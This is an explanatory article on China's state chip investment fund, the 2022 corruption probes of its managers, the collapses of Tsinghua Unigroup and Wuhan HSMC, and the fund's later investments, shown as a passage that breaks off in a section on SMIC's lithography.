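# China's Big Fund, the 2022 corruption cases, and whether subsidies can close the chip gap

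## How the Big Fund works and why its managers were investigated in 2022

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, is a Chinese state fund that buys shares in chip companies. The central government founded it in September 2014 to make the country less dependent on foreign chips, and has raised money for it in three phases, in 2014, 2019 and 2024. In the summer of 2022 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Communist Party's anti-corruption body, began to investigate the fund's president, the former head of the company that manages its money, and several of their colleagues. Many commentators took this as a verdict on Chinese chip policy as a whole, which is a much larger claim than that some officials took bribes. Judging that claim requires knowing what the fund was for, what it bought and what the investigators have alleged.

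### The chip business and the export controls

Several kinds of companies are involved in making a chip. Design firms design the circuits, mostly with software from American suppliers. Foundries make chips to other firms' designs, printing the circuits onto silicon wafers in factories called fabs. Other firms package and test the finished chips, and others build the machines used in fabs. *Xi Jinping's Vision for Tech Self-Reliance in China Runs Into Reality* (Li Yuan, 2022) describes where this work is usually done: design in the United States, manufacturing in Taiwan and South Korea, packaging and testing in China, and equipment in the Netherlands.

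Each generation of manufacturing technology is called a process node and is named in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a more advanced process, and each step down is harder than the last. The Bloomberg columnist Shuli Ren, writing in the Taipei Times, put the cost of a cutting-edge plant at more than $10 billion. Someone has to provide that money before the plant sells any chips, which is the usual economic argument for state help. Many governments besides China's accept it.

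China was stronger in chip design than in manufacturing, and weakest in equipment. *The Future of China's Semiconductor Industry*, which describes the industry as of 2021, ranked the country's cluster of design firms second in the world. China's two main foundries, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) and Hua Hong, together had about 7 percent of the world foundry market in 2019, compared with 54 percent for TSMC of Taiwan. The leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns, could serve only the 90 nm node, while fabs were already using machines from the Dutch company ASML for volume production at 7 and 5 nm.

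In October 2022, the United States restricted the sale to China of the most advanced chips, such as those used for AI, and of the machines and American expertise for making advanced chips. Glenn Tiffert, in *China's Lagging Techno-Nationalism*, describes recent US controls as aimed at the bottlenecks where Chinese equipment makers trail. The October rules cannot have prompted that summer's investigations, the first of which began about three months earlier, but Washington had been cutting off individual companies since 2018, first ZTE and then Huawei.

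### Where the money came from

The fund grew out of a State Council guideline of June 2014. According to Tiffert, the guideline set a goal for the industry to master production down to the 16 and 14 nm nodes and proposed a national fund to help pay for it. The South China Morning Post (SCMP), in *China’s state-run semiconductor fund engulfed in scandal*, names the Finance Ministry and the investment arm of China Development Bank as founders, and state-owned companies such as China Tobacco and China Mobile as other backers. The Finance Ministry held more than a quarter of the shares.

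Published figures for the fund's size differ. Phase I raised 138.7 billion yuan, but some accounts say 98.7 billion, which is the capital the fund registered at its founding. TechNode gives both numbers and labels them. Phase II, which began in 2019, came to about 204 billion yuan, for a combined total of roughly 343 billion.

The dollar figures vary with the exchange rate used. Sources put Phase I at $20 billion to $22 billion, and Phase II at $29 billion (close to the 2019 rate) or $32 billion (close to the stronger rate of early 2022). Combined totals differ for another reason. Yuan says the fund raised nearly $50 billion, while a Bloomberg story that TechCentral carried in August 2022 gives about $45 billion. Adding Phase I's registered capital, instead of the money it raised, to Phase II gives the lower figure, which probably accounts for the whole difference.

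These sums are only part of China's total spending on chips. The often-quoted estimate of $142 billion covers all Chinese chip policy, including the Big Fund. Tiffert counts $73 billion in national and local state-linked chip funds. That figure excludes grants, cheap land, reduced utility rates and concessional loans that may exceed $50 billion.

### How the fund invested

A separate company, Sino IC Capital, was the fund's sole manager when the 2022 investigations began. Caixin, a Chinese business magazine that broke much of this story, reported in *Head of Firm That Runs National Chipmaking Investment Fund Steps Down* (2020) that the investment arm of China Development Bank owned 45 percent of the company. The article uses the company's other English name, Huaxin. The fund's board set the strategy and approved major projects, while Sino IC Capital made the investments and managed the money.

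The fund did not make its investment standards public, so it is hard to say in any detail how it picked companies. Ding Wenwu, the fund's president, said in a 2017 interview that it had to serve the nation's strategic goals and also make a profit. Those aims conflict when a strategically useful company looks likely to lose money for a decade, and Yuan reports that critics complained the fund resolved the conflict by making safe investments.

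The profit aim helps to explain why the fund bought shares instead of handing out grants. Unlike a grant recipient's funder, a shareholder can sell its stake, ideally after the company has listed on a stock exchange, and reinvest the proceeds. Phase I was to make most of its investments between 2014 and 2019 and sell them between 2019 and 2024, though it might keep some for longer.

Ren describes the Big Fund as an imitation of venture capital, in which the Finance Ministry would stay out of daily investment decisions and the fund would leave the daily running of companies to businesspeople. The fund put up 49 percent of the starting capital of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of storage chips, but did not control it. The corporate-data firm Sayari counted 74 direct holdings, none of them a majority stake. Many of these were in other investment funds. Sayari traced the ownership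 down through three layers and found 2,793 entities.

Most of the money went into fabs. In Phase I manufacturing took 67 percent and chip design 17 percent, by the count of a Chinese broker that TechNode's *China’s semiconductor Big Fund executive Ding Wenwu reportedly under investigation* (2022) passes on. Stewart Randall, a consultant to chip firms, gave a breakdown in yuan in TechNode's *Why is China investigating the state-backed semiconductor Big Fund* (2022): about 30 billion for foundries, 20 billion for design, 19 billion for memory, 10 billion for packaging and testing, and only 2 billion for equipment. (His figures add up to well under the full 138.7 billion, so they are best read as proportions.)

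Phase II was supposed to focus more on materials and equipment. By August 2022, according to Randall's numbers, it had invested 86.9 billion yuan, but only roughly 500 million of that had gone to equipment. ASML spent the equivalent of 17.7 billion yuan on research and development in 2021 alone. Just before the export controls, then, the fund had put very little into the segment where China was most exposed. Randall acknowledges that chip manufacturing costs far more than equipment research. That is fair, but it does not come close to explaining why foundries received more than a hundred times as much as equipment.

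Local governments invested alongside the Big Fund. By 2019, China's government-backed chip funds had reached a combined total of almost 500 billion yuan, according to an industry association estimate cited by SCMP, which is close to Tiffert's $73 billion. State money was meant to signal official approval and attract several times its own value from other investors. Ren gives the example of Hubei province, whose general industrial fund started with 40 billion yuan from the provincial government. Officials hoped to raise 200 billion yuan for sub-funds and then attract a further trillion, nearly a third of the province's annual output. Much of the outside money in such schemes came from banks' wealth-management products and local governments' own borrowing vehicles, so a good deal of the "private" capital was indirectly public debt.

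Local officials also took far bigger risks than the Big Fund did. In 2017, the government of Huaiyin district, whose annual budget was then 2.56 billion yuan, put more than 2 billion into a start-up called Dehuai Semiconductor. In Randall's experience, a room full of politicians would make such decisions with one or two industry experts present. Many of the worst examples of billions wasted on Chinese chips are local projects, in which the Big Fund's managers were not necessarily involved.

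### Where the design left room for graft

A Big Fund investment gave a company more than cash. Investors and start-ups treated it as a blessing from Beijing, as SCMP's *US-China tech war* reports, and assumed that the state would not let one of its own institutions take losses. A company backed by the fund could borrow more and list at a higher price. A small group at one management company chose which companies to back, using criteria that outsiders could not check.

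Chip firms rushed to offer directorships to the fund's executives and, in SCMP's account, gave them generous financial incentives. Yang Zhengfan, a deputy manager at Sino IC Capital, sat on the boards of at least ten listed chip companies. A shareholder with a large stake will normally want a board seat, so the seats alone do not prove corruption. But some Big Fund executives grew rich along with the founders when the companies went public, according to SCMP's *Three more China chip fund executives caught in corruption probe*. An official who can decide whether the state buys in before a listing, and who gains personally if the listing goes well, has a conflict of interest even if nobody pays a bribe.

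The people and institutions involved in the fund had other close ties. Ding had run the industry ministry's electronic information department before he took over the fund. Lu Jun, the first head of Sino IC Capital, came from China Development Bank, which part-owned both the fund and its manager. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate whose projects the fund financed, became a minority shareholder of the fund while Ding was in charge.

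Passive stakes made this worse, I think it is fair to infer, though the inference is about incentives and not about any known crime.

A fund that owns 49 percent of a company but leaves others to run it cannot easily see how the company spends its money.

### The investigations

In November 2021 the authorities announced the first investigations, into two executives linked to a firm that managed capital for the Big Fund. Most of the cases, including the famous ones, followed in the summer of 2022.

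| Person | Post | What became public in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu Jun | Head of Sino IC Capital from 2014 to 2020 | CCDI notice, 15 July |
| Ding Wenwu | President of the Big Fund | Press reports from 28 July; CCDI notice, 30 July |
| Wang Wenzhong | Partner at Hongtai, which ran a sub-fund of the Big Fund | Chinese media reported that the authorities took him away on the same day as Ding |
| Yang Zhengfan | Deputy manager at Sino IC Capital | Caixin report at the end of July; CCDI notice, 9 August |
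| Du Yang | Former director at Sino IC Capital | CCDI notice, 9 August |
| Liu Yang | Former manager at Sino IC Capital | CCDI notice, 9 August |
| Ren Kai | Vice-president of Sino IC Capital | Under investigation from September |

The CCDI said almost nothing about what these people had done. Its notice on Lu cited only "suspected severe violations of discipline and law", according to Caixin's *Another Chip Investment Bigwig Faces Corruption Probe* (2022). Bloomberg News' *China Probes Head of State Chip Fund on Serious Law Violation* (2022) reports the same wording in the notice on Ding, and the notices of 9 August used nearly the same wording. The phrase usually means corruption, but the notices are only announcements of suspicion by a party body. Normally, the CCDI investigates, the party expels the official, prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, and a court gives a verdict.

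Only Lu's case visibly moved along this path. On 19 January 2023 the CCDI announced his expulsion from the party for taking bribes, embezzling public funds and abusing his position. Ann Cao reports in *Former China chip fund executive expelled from Communist Party for bribery, graft* that Lu had also bought and decorated company properties for his own enjoyment and accepted gifts that could have affected how he did his job. The investigators then passed the case to prosecutors, who were to decide on charges, according to Caixin's *Ex-Manager of China’s Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Handed Over to Prosecutors* (2023).

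Searches in Chinese and English found no later indictment, verdict or sentence for Lu or Ding as of 2026. That does not clear either man, since a trial could have taken place without a report reaching the open web. As of January 2023, the authorities had not disclosed the results of the investigations into Ding, Wang or Ren. Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) reports that a court convicted Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, and gave him a suspended death sentence in 2025. Zhao's company received money from the fund, but he was never one of the fund's managers.

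For the fund itself, the public record contains detailed findings against only one man, and they come from the party. The record gives no total for the money stolen and identifies no investment that Lu or anyone else made because of a bribe.

### Theft or missed targets

Two explanations circulated at the time. The simpler one was that officials stole and Beijing caught them. Jordan Schneider, then an analyst at the research firm Rhodium Group, told Bloomberg that putting tens of billions of dollars into any industry, including trains and airports, will bring illicit dealings. The findings against Lu fit this explanation. *China's Chip Industry Could Be Shaken Up by State Fund Chief's Probe* (Qian, 2022) cites someone at Tsinghua Unigroup as saying that the fund had spent two years on auditing work and had hardly invested on a large scale. A long audit followed by arrests is consistent with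 an ordinary fraud inquiry, although Unigroup was not a neutral observer and the claim about investment was exaggerated, since Phase II had paid out 86.9 billion yuan.

The other explanation is that the managers were investigated because the fund had failed to deliver. Bloomberg's August story, citing unnamed people familiar with top officials' thinking, reported that the officials were angry that so much money had not produced breakthroughs like those of earlier national projects. These people said senior officials read a review of the chip sector in July 2022 and concluded that companies may have overstated their advances and that many investments had come to nothing. Yuan also thought Xi Jinping was unhappy with the results, and pointed out that Xi had replaced the industry minister, who was himself under investigation, with the official who led the development of China's first home-built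 passenger jet. Schneider wondered in the Taipei Times (2022) whether Beijing was looking for "fall men" for a disappointing industrial policy.

The Made in China 2025 plan had called for China to make 40 percent of the chips it used by 2020, but it made only about 16 percent. Chinese-owned firms made under 6 percent.

The timing is inconclusive. The investigations began in November 2021, so a review in July 2022 cannot have prompted them, which favours theft as the explanation. But Bloomberg's sources date the anger itself to late 2021, when Unigroup was starting to fail. They also said the minister's case had no direct connection with the Big Fund, which removes one of the more striking pieces of evidence for a purge.

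The fund had done rather well by its own standards, which makes it hard to explain the investigations as punishment for missed targets. Phase I had backed SMIC, YMTC and the packaging firm JCET, all leaders in the Chinese industry, and it seemed to be performing well financially. Ren found it "intriguing" that investigators had pursued a fund with such results. If Beijing wanted to punish failure, the local governments would have been easier to go after.

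The two readings can also both be true. Where gifts and board seats are common, officials have to choose whose to investigate, and leaders who feel let down will look harder. The graft was most likely real, at least in Lu's case, and the leadership's disappointment probably helps explain why the inquiry spread so far and so fast. The role of disappointment is less certain than the graft because the evidence for it comes from anonymous sources and inference.

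Beijing's next steps suggest that it blamed the managers more than the fund's method. Caixin's *China’s Scandal-Plagued Semiconductor ‘Big Fund’ Gets New Chief* (2023) reported that Zhang Xin replaced Ding as president in March 2023. Like Ding, Zhang came from the industry ministry, and had been a senior inspector in its planning department. Schneider had predicted that fear would make the fund invest more conservatively. The fund went quiet for some months after the investigations, but it was investing again by early 2023, and that year it put 14.56 billion yuan into one memory-chip company, Changxin Xinqiao. In 2024 the government raised 344 billion yuan for Phase III, about as much as for the first two phases combined.

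## How Tsinghua Unigroup and Wuhan Hongxin failed

Tsinghua Unigroup and Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (HSMC) are the best-known failures of China's chip drive. Both ran out of money in 2020, but they had little else in common. Unigroup owned factories and sold products, and it failed because it could not refinance its debts. HSMC never made a chip, and its founders probably never intended to make any.

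### How Unigroup grew

Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Unigroup in 1988 to commercialise its research, and the company remained obscure for two decades. Zhao Weiguo, an engineering graduate of the university, had meanwhile built up a private firm, Beijing Jiankun Investment Group, with interests in energy and real estate. Xiao's *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* dates Jiankun's purchase of a large stake in Unigroup to 2009, while Caixin puts it in 2010. Zhao became chairman soon afterwards. The university kept 51 percent, according to Yole Group's *Tsinghua Unigroup restructuring receives go ahead from court*. Zhao was therefore running a company that lenders regarded as state-owned, though he privately owned a good part of it.

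Zhao looked for takeover targets on financial websites, where he came across Spreadtrum, a Chinese designer of phone chips listed on Nasdaq, in late 2012. Unigroup bought it in 2013 for $1.78 billion, bought its rival RDA Microelectronics the next year, and merged the two into Unisoc. In 2015 Unigroup paid Hewlett-Packard about $2.3 billion for 51 percent of H3C, a Chinese supplier of business computing equipment, and some related businesses. It founded the memory maker YMTC in 2016, and in 2018 it agreed to buy Linxens, a French maker of chip connectors, for $2.6 billion.

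Zhao also wanted much larger companies, and at one point even hoped to buy TSMC. Xiao reports that in 2015 US national security objections stopped Unigroup's bids for the disk-drive maker Western Digital and the memory maker Micron, and that similar objections stopped it from buying stakes in leading chip packaging and testing firms in Taiwan. The Micron and Taiwanese deals would have given Unigroup businesses with established technology and customers. Without them, it had to build its memory business from nothing, which was slower.

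Unigroup's total assets grew from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019. Besides chips, the company had spent money on unprofitable businesses ranging from real estate to online gambling, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper.

### Short loans for long projects

Chip factories take years to earn back their cost, but Unigroup paid for its expansion largely with debt, much of it due long before then. At the end of June 2020 it had 156.7 billion yuan of interest-bearing debt, of which 81.4 billion was due within a year, according to Shen (2020), in *Prestigious University's Chipmaking Progeny Fails to Buy Back 1 Billion Yuan Bond*. Xiao also mentions a reported 150 billion yuan of state support in 2017 from China Development Bank and the Big Fund. That is more than the Big Fund's entire Phase I, so most of it was presumably bank credit, and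 Unigroup may never have drawn all of it.

A company in this position survives only while lenders keep renewing their loans, and Unigroup's lenders had been counting on the university to support it. In 2018 Tsinghua began selling its stake in the company as part of a wider reform. From March 2019 Unigroup could no longer issue new bonds (Qin, 2025, *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*), but it lasted another 20 months.

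| Date in 2020 | What Unigroup or a subsidiary failed to do | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Buy back a perpetual bond, as it had reportedly said it would | 1 billion yuan |
| 15 November | Repay a bond that had come due | 1.3 billion yuan |
| 10 December | Pay a year's interest on a 5 billion yuan bond | 260 million yuan |
| 10 December | Repay the principal of a dollar bond | $450 million |

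The refusal in October was not a default, since the terms let Unigroup keep the bond outstanding at a new interest rate, but it showed investors that cash was short. In November most creditors voted to give the company more time, but lawyers ruled the vote invalid, according to Caixin's *Tsinghua Unigroup Fails to Extend $197 Million Bond Payment* (2020). The missed dollar payment in December did the most damage. It put three more bonds worth $2 billion in default under cross-default clauses, which apply when a borrower fails to pay another debt. Caixin's *End Could Be Nigh for Tsinghua Unigroup as Defaults Mount* (2020) quotes analysts at two Chinese financial firms who blamed weak cash flow from the group's own businesses and its dependence on new borrowing to cover the shortfall, rather than theft.

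Unigroup's bankruptcy proceedings began in July 2021. A consortium led by two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and Beijing Jianguang Asset Management, beat the internet company Alibaba for the right to rescue Unigroup, over Zhao's protests. State-affiliated funds also took part. *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (Ding, 2022) reports that on 11 July 2022 the consortium's holding company took over all of Unigroup, and Wise Road's Li Bin replaced Zhao as chairman. The university and Jiankun lost their entire holdings. Creditors were to receive $8.94 billion in cash, plus shares in exchange for some of their claims, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s Tsinghua Unigroup completes debt restructuring, ownership change*.

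The restructuring also left the industry with less new capacity, because Unigroup dropped plans for two memory fabs, one for storage chips and one for working memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tsinghua scraps 3D NAND and DRAM fabs*.

### What became of YMTC and Unisoc

YMTC, the most valuable company Unigroup had started, survived Unigroup's collapse. In July 2021, YMTC described Unigroup as merely "one of the financial investors" and assured customers that YMTC had plenty of capital (*Statement*, 2021). The restructuring then separated the two companies, and Unigroup's stake in YMTC went to an investment company owned by the Hubei government. YMTC now has no controlling shareholder. Its largest investor, Hubei Changsheng Development, owns 26.5 percent, and Phase II of the Big Fund also owns a stake, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Giant YMTC Starts Shanghai IPO Preparations*.

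Unigroup would have had to wait years for its investment in YMTC to pay off. YMTC's parent company lost 19.18 billion yuan in 2023, seven years after its founding. It then made 6.77 billion in 2024, 14.21 billion in 2025 and 33.38 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026). A shortage of storage memory had pushed prices up, so the last figure may not be repeatable. The investment helped ruin Unigroup in 2020 but looked very good by 2026, when it belonged to other owners.

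Unisoc has had a harder time. Unigroup remained its largest shareholder, with 35.23 percent, but the bankruptcy delayed plans to list Unisoc on Shanghai's STAR Market, which requires a company to have had the same controller for two years. A lawsuit over shares promised to employees froze 8.37 percent of the stock. In June 2023 Unigroup removed Unisoc's chairman, who had resisted a plan for Unisoc to buy another of the new owners' chip ventures. The following year Unisoc was close to raising more than 4 billion yuan, much of it from state-owned investors, at a valuation of about 66 billion, according to Caixin's *Unigroup-Backed Phone Chip Designer Valued at $9.1 Billion* (2024). Its revenue was 14 billion yuan in 2022, but it had not yet made a profit. It has since filed its first papers for a listing, according to Liang's *China-backed IC designer Unisoc kicks off IPO process amid push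 for profitability*.

### Zhao's conviction

The authorities detained Zhao on 16 July 2022, five days after the new owners took over and one day after the CCDI announced its investigation of Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital. They also detained Li Luyuan, a business partner of Zhao's who owned 15 percent of Jiankun and chaired a property company linked to Unigroup. In March 2023 the CCDI accused Zhao of taking bribes and of seeking illegal gains for relatives and friends, according to Caixin's *Former Chief of Chip Giant Unigroup Charged With Corruption* (2023). Zhao pleaded guilty at trial that September.

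On 14 May 2025 the Intermediate People's Court of Jilin city, in north-east China, convicted Zhao of three offences, none of which was bribery. *Chip-making company head sentenced to death for embezzlement* (Cui, 2025) describes the court's findings.

The embezzlement involved real estate that Unigroup should have bought. Between 2018 and 2021, Zhao arranged for a company controlled by Li to buy it at a low price. The difference in value was more than 470 million yuan, which the court treated as stolen state property. The offence of profiting relatives and friends ran from 2014 to 2021. Zhao gave profitable business to Li and others, or had Unigroup overpay Li's companies for managing construction, which cost the state more than 890 million yuan. Finally, in 2019 Zhao had a listed company under his control lease projects to one of Li's companies for too little, at a loss of 46.45 million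 yuan.

Qin reports that these deals mainly concerned a science park in Beijing's Tongzhou district and the campus built around YMTC's factory. The graft took place in property and construction, where prices are easy to manipulate and no knowledge of chips is needed.

The court sentenced Zhao to death with a two-year reprieve and confiscated all his personal property. This normally means life in prison, because the state carries out the execution only if the prisoner commits further crimes during the two years. Xiao thinks Zhao could be out in as little as 15 years. The court gave the reprieve because Zhao had confessed, disclosed offences that investigators did not know about and returned the embezzled property, all of which the authorities recovered. No appeal has been reported.

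### How much of the collapse was graft

The sums in the verdict add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, less than 1 percent of Unigroup's interest-bearing debt in June 2020 and under 2 percent of what it had to repay within the following year. The total is slightly more than the bond on which Unigroup first defaulted, so an honest chairman might have paid that bond, but a $450 million payment, roughly twice as large, came due less than a month later. Much of the 1.4 billion was also never cash that Unigroup could have used, because the property deal deprived it of a gain and some of the losses came after the default.

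Xiao suspects that the court's figures are only a fraction of the waste and corruption under Zhao. That may well be right, since courts count only what prosecutors can prove. But for theft to be the main cause of the default, the hidden amount would have to be dozens of times the proven amount, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

Weak oversight is a more plausible link. If a chairman can send contracts to a business partner for seven years without anyone stopping him, probably nobody is scrutinising the takeovers either. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, told SCMP that companies like Unigroup had come to expect endless state money without having to make sound decisions. On that view, the graft and the debt had a common cause, but Unigroup would probably have defaulted even under an honest chairman who was as eager to buy companies.

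### Wuhan Hongxin

HSMC's story begins with Bao Enbao, who called himself Cao Shan. He had only a primary-school education, and his business cards described him as a vice-president of TSMC or of Acer's New York office, which did not exist. Much of what follows comes from an investigation by the Chinese business site 36Kr that is no longer on the site. Boyd's *Billion Dollar Heist* translates it, and Gan's *Out of bargaining chips* summarizes it. Caixin and the South China Morning Post separately confirmed the main points.

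Cao had already tried Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing when he found a backer in Dongxihu, a district of Wuhan. In November 2017 his newly registered company and the district government set up HSMC. Cao's side was to put in 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of the shares, and the district 200 million for 10 percent. Cao's side never paid its 1.8 billion but ran the company anyway. The district paid its 200 million, then added about 8 billion in two injections in January and March 2019. HSMC's general manager, Li Xueyan, had previously run a restaurant and sold liquor and traditional medicine.

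HSMC announced it would make chips at nodes from 90 nm down to 7 nm. Experienced foundries work their way down one node at a time. When an employee asked why HSMC would not do the same, Cao answered that a 65 nm project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14 nm project 120 billion.

To look credible, the company needed engineers. It offered a recruitment agent 1 million yuan to bring in Chiang Shang-yi, who had led research and development at TSMC, and Chiang became chief executive in the summer of 2019. Other engineers followed, some for double their old salaries. ASML agreed to sell HSMC a lithography machine because of Chiang's reputation, after its inspectors visited and praised the team. The machine arrived that December to a ceremony with patriotic banners.

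The factory got a deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine, the older type. Peng reports in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that the Wuhan government had said it was getting China's first extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, the newest type. Analysts told Caixin that the DUV machine could help make 7 nm chips but that China already had several like it (*Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ*, 2020). On 20 January 2020, about a month after the ceremony, HSMC pledged the unused machine to a local bank for a loan of 580 million yuan, without telling Chiang.

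HSMC gave the main contract to Torch, a local firm that had never built a chip factory, and copied the design from another company's old plant. The factory's floor was not level, and its ceiling was too low for the lithography machine. Torch also transferred money to HSMC, including 435 million yuan in a single transfer in May 2019, and took out a bank loan on HSMC's behalf. When HSMC stopped paying, Torch could not pay its subcontractors and workers. In November 2019 subcontractors sued for 41 million yuan, and the court froze HSMC's bank account and the land for the second phase of the factory. Two months later, just before the New Year holiday, construction workers whom Torch owed 50 million yuan in wages stormed the district government's offices.

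Chiang resigned in June 2020. On 30 July the district announced that the project could not continue for lack of funds, and in November it took over the whole company. Zhang visited the site the following March and found unfinished buildings and a few former employees asking for compensation (*China's semiconductors*, 2021).

### Where HSMC's money came from and went

The 128 billion yuan often described as HSMC's loss was its planned investment. Peng writes that 128 billion "has vanished", while conceding that it is unclear how much arrived. A July 2020 local government report, cited by Caixin, put the shortfall at 112.3 billion, which leaves 15.7 billion, about an eighth of the plan. 36Kr found a similar figure, 15.3 billion, in Wuhan planning records for the end of 2019. The district's documented payments come to a little over 8 billion, and the source of the rest is unclear.

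It is harder to say how much of this money was stolen. 36Kr estimated that HSMC should still have had 12.4 billion yuan after paying its bills, but by July 2020 it held only a little over 10 million. Some of the money went to firms tied to its managers. For instance, a consultancy run by Li Xueyan's brother paid engineers to write up their former employers' technology, then sold the documents to HSMC. But 36Kr's estimate assumes that all 15.3 billion yuan arrived as cash, and official investment totals can include work that hasn't been paid for yet. Cao and the other senior figures disappeared, and no published verdict settles the matter. Still, the false identity and the unpaid 1.8 billion yuan are strong evidence of fraud.

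The Big Fund does not appear to have put money into HSMC. 36Kr found that the money invested up to March 2019 came from the Dongxihu government, and Peng reports that the project got no more central funding because it lacked the necessary land and environmental documents.

### The other local failures and the NDRC's warning

Other chip projects failed besides HSMC. In May 2020 a $10 billion project in Chengdu shut down after two years, and in July a $3 billion one in Nanjing went bankrupt owing wages and taxes. These seem to be the GlobalFoundries and Tacoma projects that Peng lists alongside HSMC. GlobalFoundries is an established American foundry, so having an experienced partner did not guarantee success. Dehuai, the start-up that Huaiyin district in Huaian had backed, also failed; some English-language accounts call it HiDM. So did QXIC, which planned an advanced foundry in Jinan, though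 its finances have received far less scrutiny than HSMC's.

In October 2020 Meng Wei, a spokeswoman for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's central planning agency, said that companies with no experience, technology or talent had "blindly" gone into chips. The NDRC told local governments to assess the risks of large projects better, and said that whoever supported a project would be held responsible if it caused heavy losses.

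On paper that was a real change, because local officials had previously gained from announcing a fab and lost little if it failed. It is unclear whether Beijing ever punished anyone under the rule. The wider boom continued despite the warning. Chinese chip companies closed more than 820 private fundraising deals between January 2021 and mid-2022, and SCMP found in August 2022 that local governments were still eagerly courting fabs.

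### Why local governments paid anyway

Dongxihu's officials wanted a chip factory like YMTC's successful one in a rival district of the same city. An investor told 36Kr that local governments see everyone else making chips and ask why they shouldn't too. Kevin Xu, a technology writer whom Boyd quotes, says Beijing sets broad goals and local officials compete for high-profile projects to meet them, because results bring promotion. In the first half of 2020, more than 29 cities secured chip projects.

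Officials could easily have checked some of what went wrong. A call to TSMC would have exposed Cao. But a district government could not judge whether a 14 nm plan was realistic, whether the factory design would work, or how special the ASML machine was. It had to rely on the judgment of others, and at HSMC those judgments all depended on one another. The district's money helped attract Chiang, Chiang's name brought in the engineers and the machine, and these made the district's investment look sound.

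Song Chunyu, a vice-president of the computer maker Lenovo, suggests investors first ask whether the founder is an industry veteran and whether the goals are realistic. HSMC met neither test in 2017, but by late 2019 Chiang's presence would have reassured most people who asked. Other districts also learn little from these failures. A veteran investor told 36Kr that it is hard to tell fraud from incompetence once a fab has collapsed, and that local governments that find fraud usually absorb the loss and stop talking about it.

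## What the funded companies have achieved under export controls

Beijing kept funding the chip industry after the arrests and the failed fabs, launching Phase III of the Big Fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). Lim (2024), in *China is ‘doubling down’ on local chip development*, reports that the Finance Ministry is the largest shareholder and that state-owned banks and investment firms linked to local governments also hold shares. Phase I relied more on industrial companies, so state banks now seem to carry more of the risk. Lu Jun, the former head of Sino IC Capital, was referred to prosecutors in January 2023, and Lim reports that they indicted him for bribery in March 2024.

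Phase III is nearly as large as the US CHIPS Act, which offered $53 billion in incentives for chip plants in America. But TSMC spent about $30 billion on plant and equipment in 2024, so all of Phase III would cover little more than a year and a half of the company's investment.

### What Phase III has bought

The earlier phases neglected equipment makers and materials suppliers, and the latter received about 1 percent of Phase I's money, according to industry data cited by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce (2025). Phase III was meant to change this. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), which relays an account by the Chinese trade site ijiwei, describes three tracks. A sub-fund called Guotou Jixin buys stakes in equipment and materials companies and has been the most active. Another, Huaxin Dingxin, covers advanced packaging and reusable chip designs, and a third arm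 invests in AI chips.

| Recipient | Business | Phase III's investment |
|---|---|---|
| Piotech Jianke | Machines that bond stacked chips together | 450 million yuan |
| Shenyang Zhengxin | Holding company for Compart, which makes gas-flow parts for chip machines | Stake, July 2026 |
| Tiansui Xinyuan | Image-processing designs for cars | 300 million yuan for 31.58 percent |
| Anhui Juhe Microelectronics | Advanced packaging | 18 percent |
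| AKM Meadville | Substrates, the bases on which packaged chips sit | Stake |
| YunSilicon, TsingMicro, Beijing Aijieko Xin | AI chips and the chips that connect them | Stakes |
| Hua Hong's third Wuxi fab | Foundry for specialty chips | 15 percent, about $625 million |

Most of these investments are small. Piotech Jianke, a toolmaker and one of the flagship deals, had revenue of only 1.15 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost 37.5 million. It is also the only item on ijiwei's list directly linked to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory used beside AI chips, so the August 2026 reports of a turn to HBM are based on this one company.

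The Compart deal brought in foreign expertise. Shenyang Zhengxin's subsidiary took control of the Singapore-based company in May 2025, more than a year before Guotou Jixin became a shareholder, according to 券商中国's *利好来袭，国家大基金行动曝光，涉及A股半导体大牛股* (2026), a Chinese financial report. Compart has over 70 percent of the world market for one type of gas-flow block and sells to the leading foreign toolmakers.

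Phase III has added equipment and AI chips to the fund's business, but it still invests in fabs. Ijiwei's account, which has Phase III turning away from mature fabs, was out of date two months later. In October 2026 Huaxin Dingxin, supposedly the packaging fund, took 15 percent of Hua Hong's new fab in Wuxi, according to *华虹宏力旗下无锡三期半导体公司增资约41.6亿美元 国家大基金三期旗下基金等入股* (2026) in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. The fab's registered capital is $4.17 billion, so the stake is worth over 4 billion yuan, about nine times the sum that went to Piotech Jianke.

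The fund also became the third-largest shareholder of SMIC, China's biggest foundry, in June 2026, through a share swap that involved no new cash. Cao (2026) reports that SMIC issued 547 million shares, worth 40.6 billion yuan, to the Big Fund and four other investors in exchange for their combined 49 percent of SMIC's Beijing subsidiary. The swap gave SMIC no additional factory, but the fund has made a paper gain, since the share price rose from about 74 yuan in the swap to 111.72 yuan by 12 November.

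### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips without EUV

Export controls have kept Chinese foundries from buying EUV lithography machines, so SMIC prints its most advanced chips with the older DUV type. The difficulty comes from optics. The smallest distance at which a machine can repeat a line, called the pitch, is roughly

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ aperture

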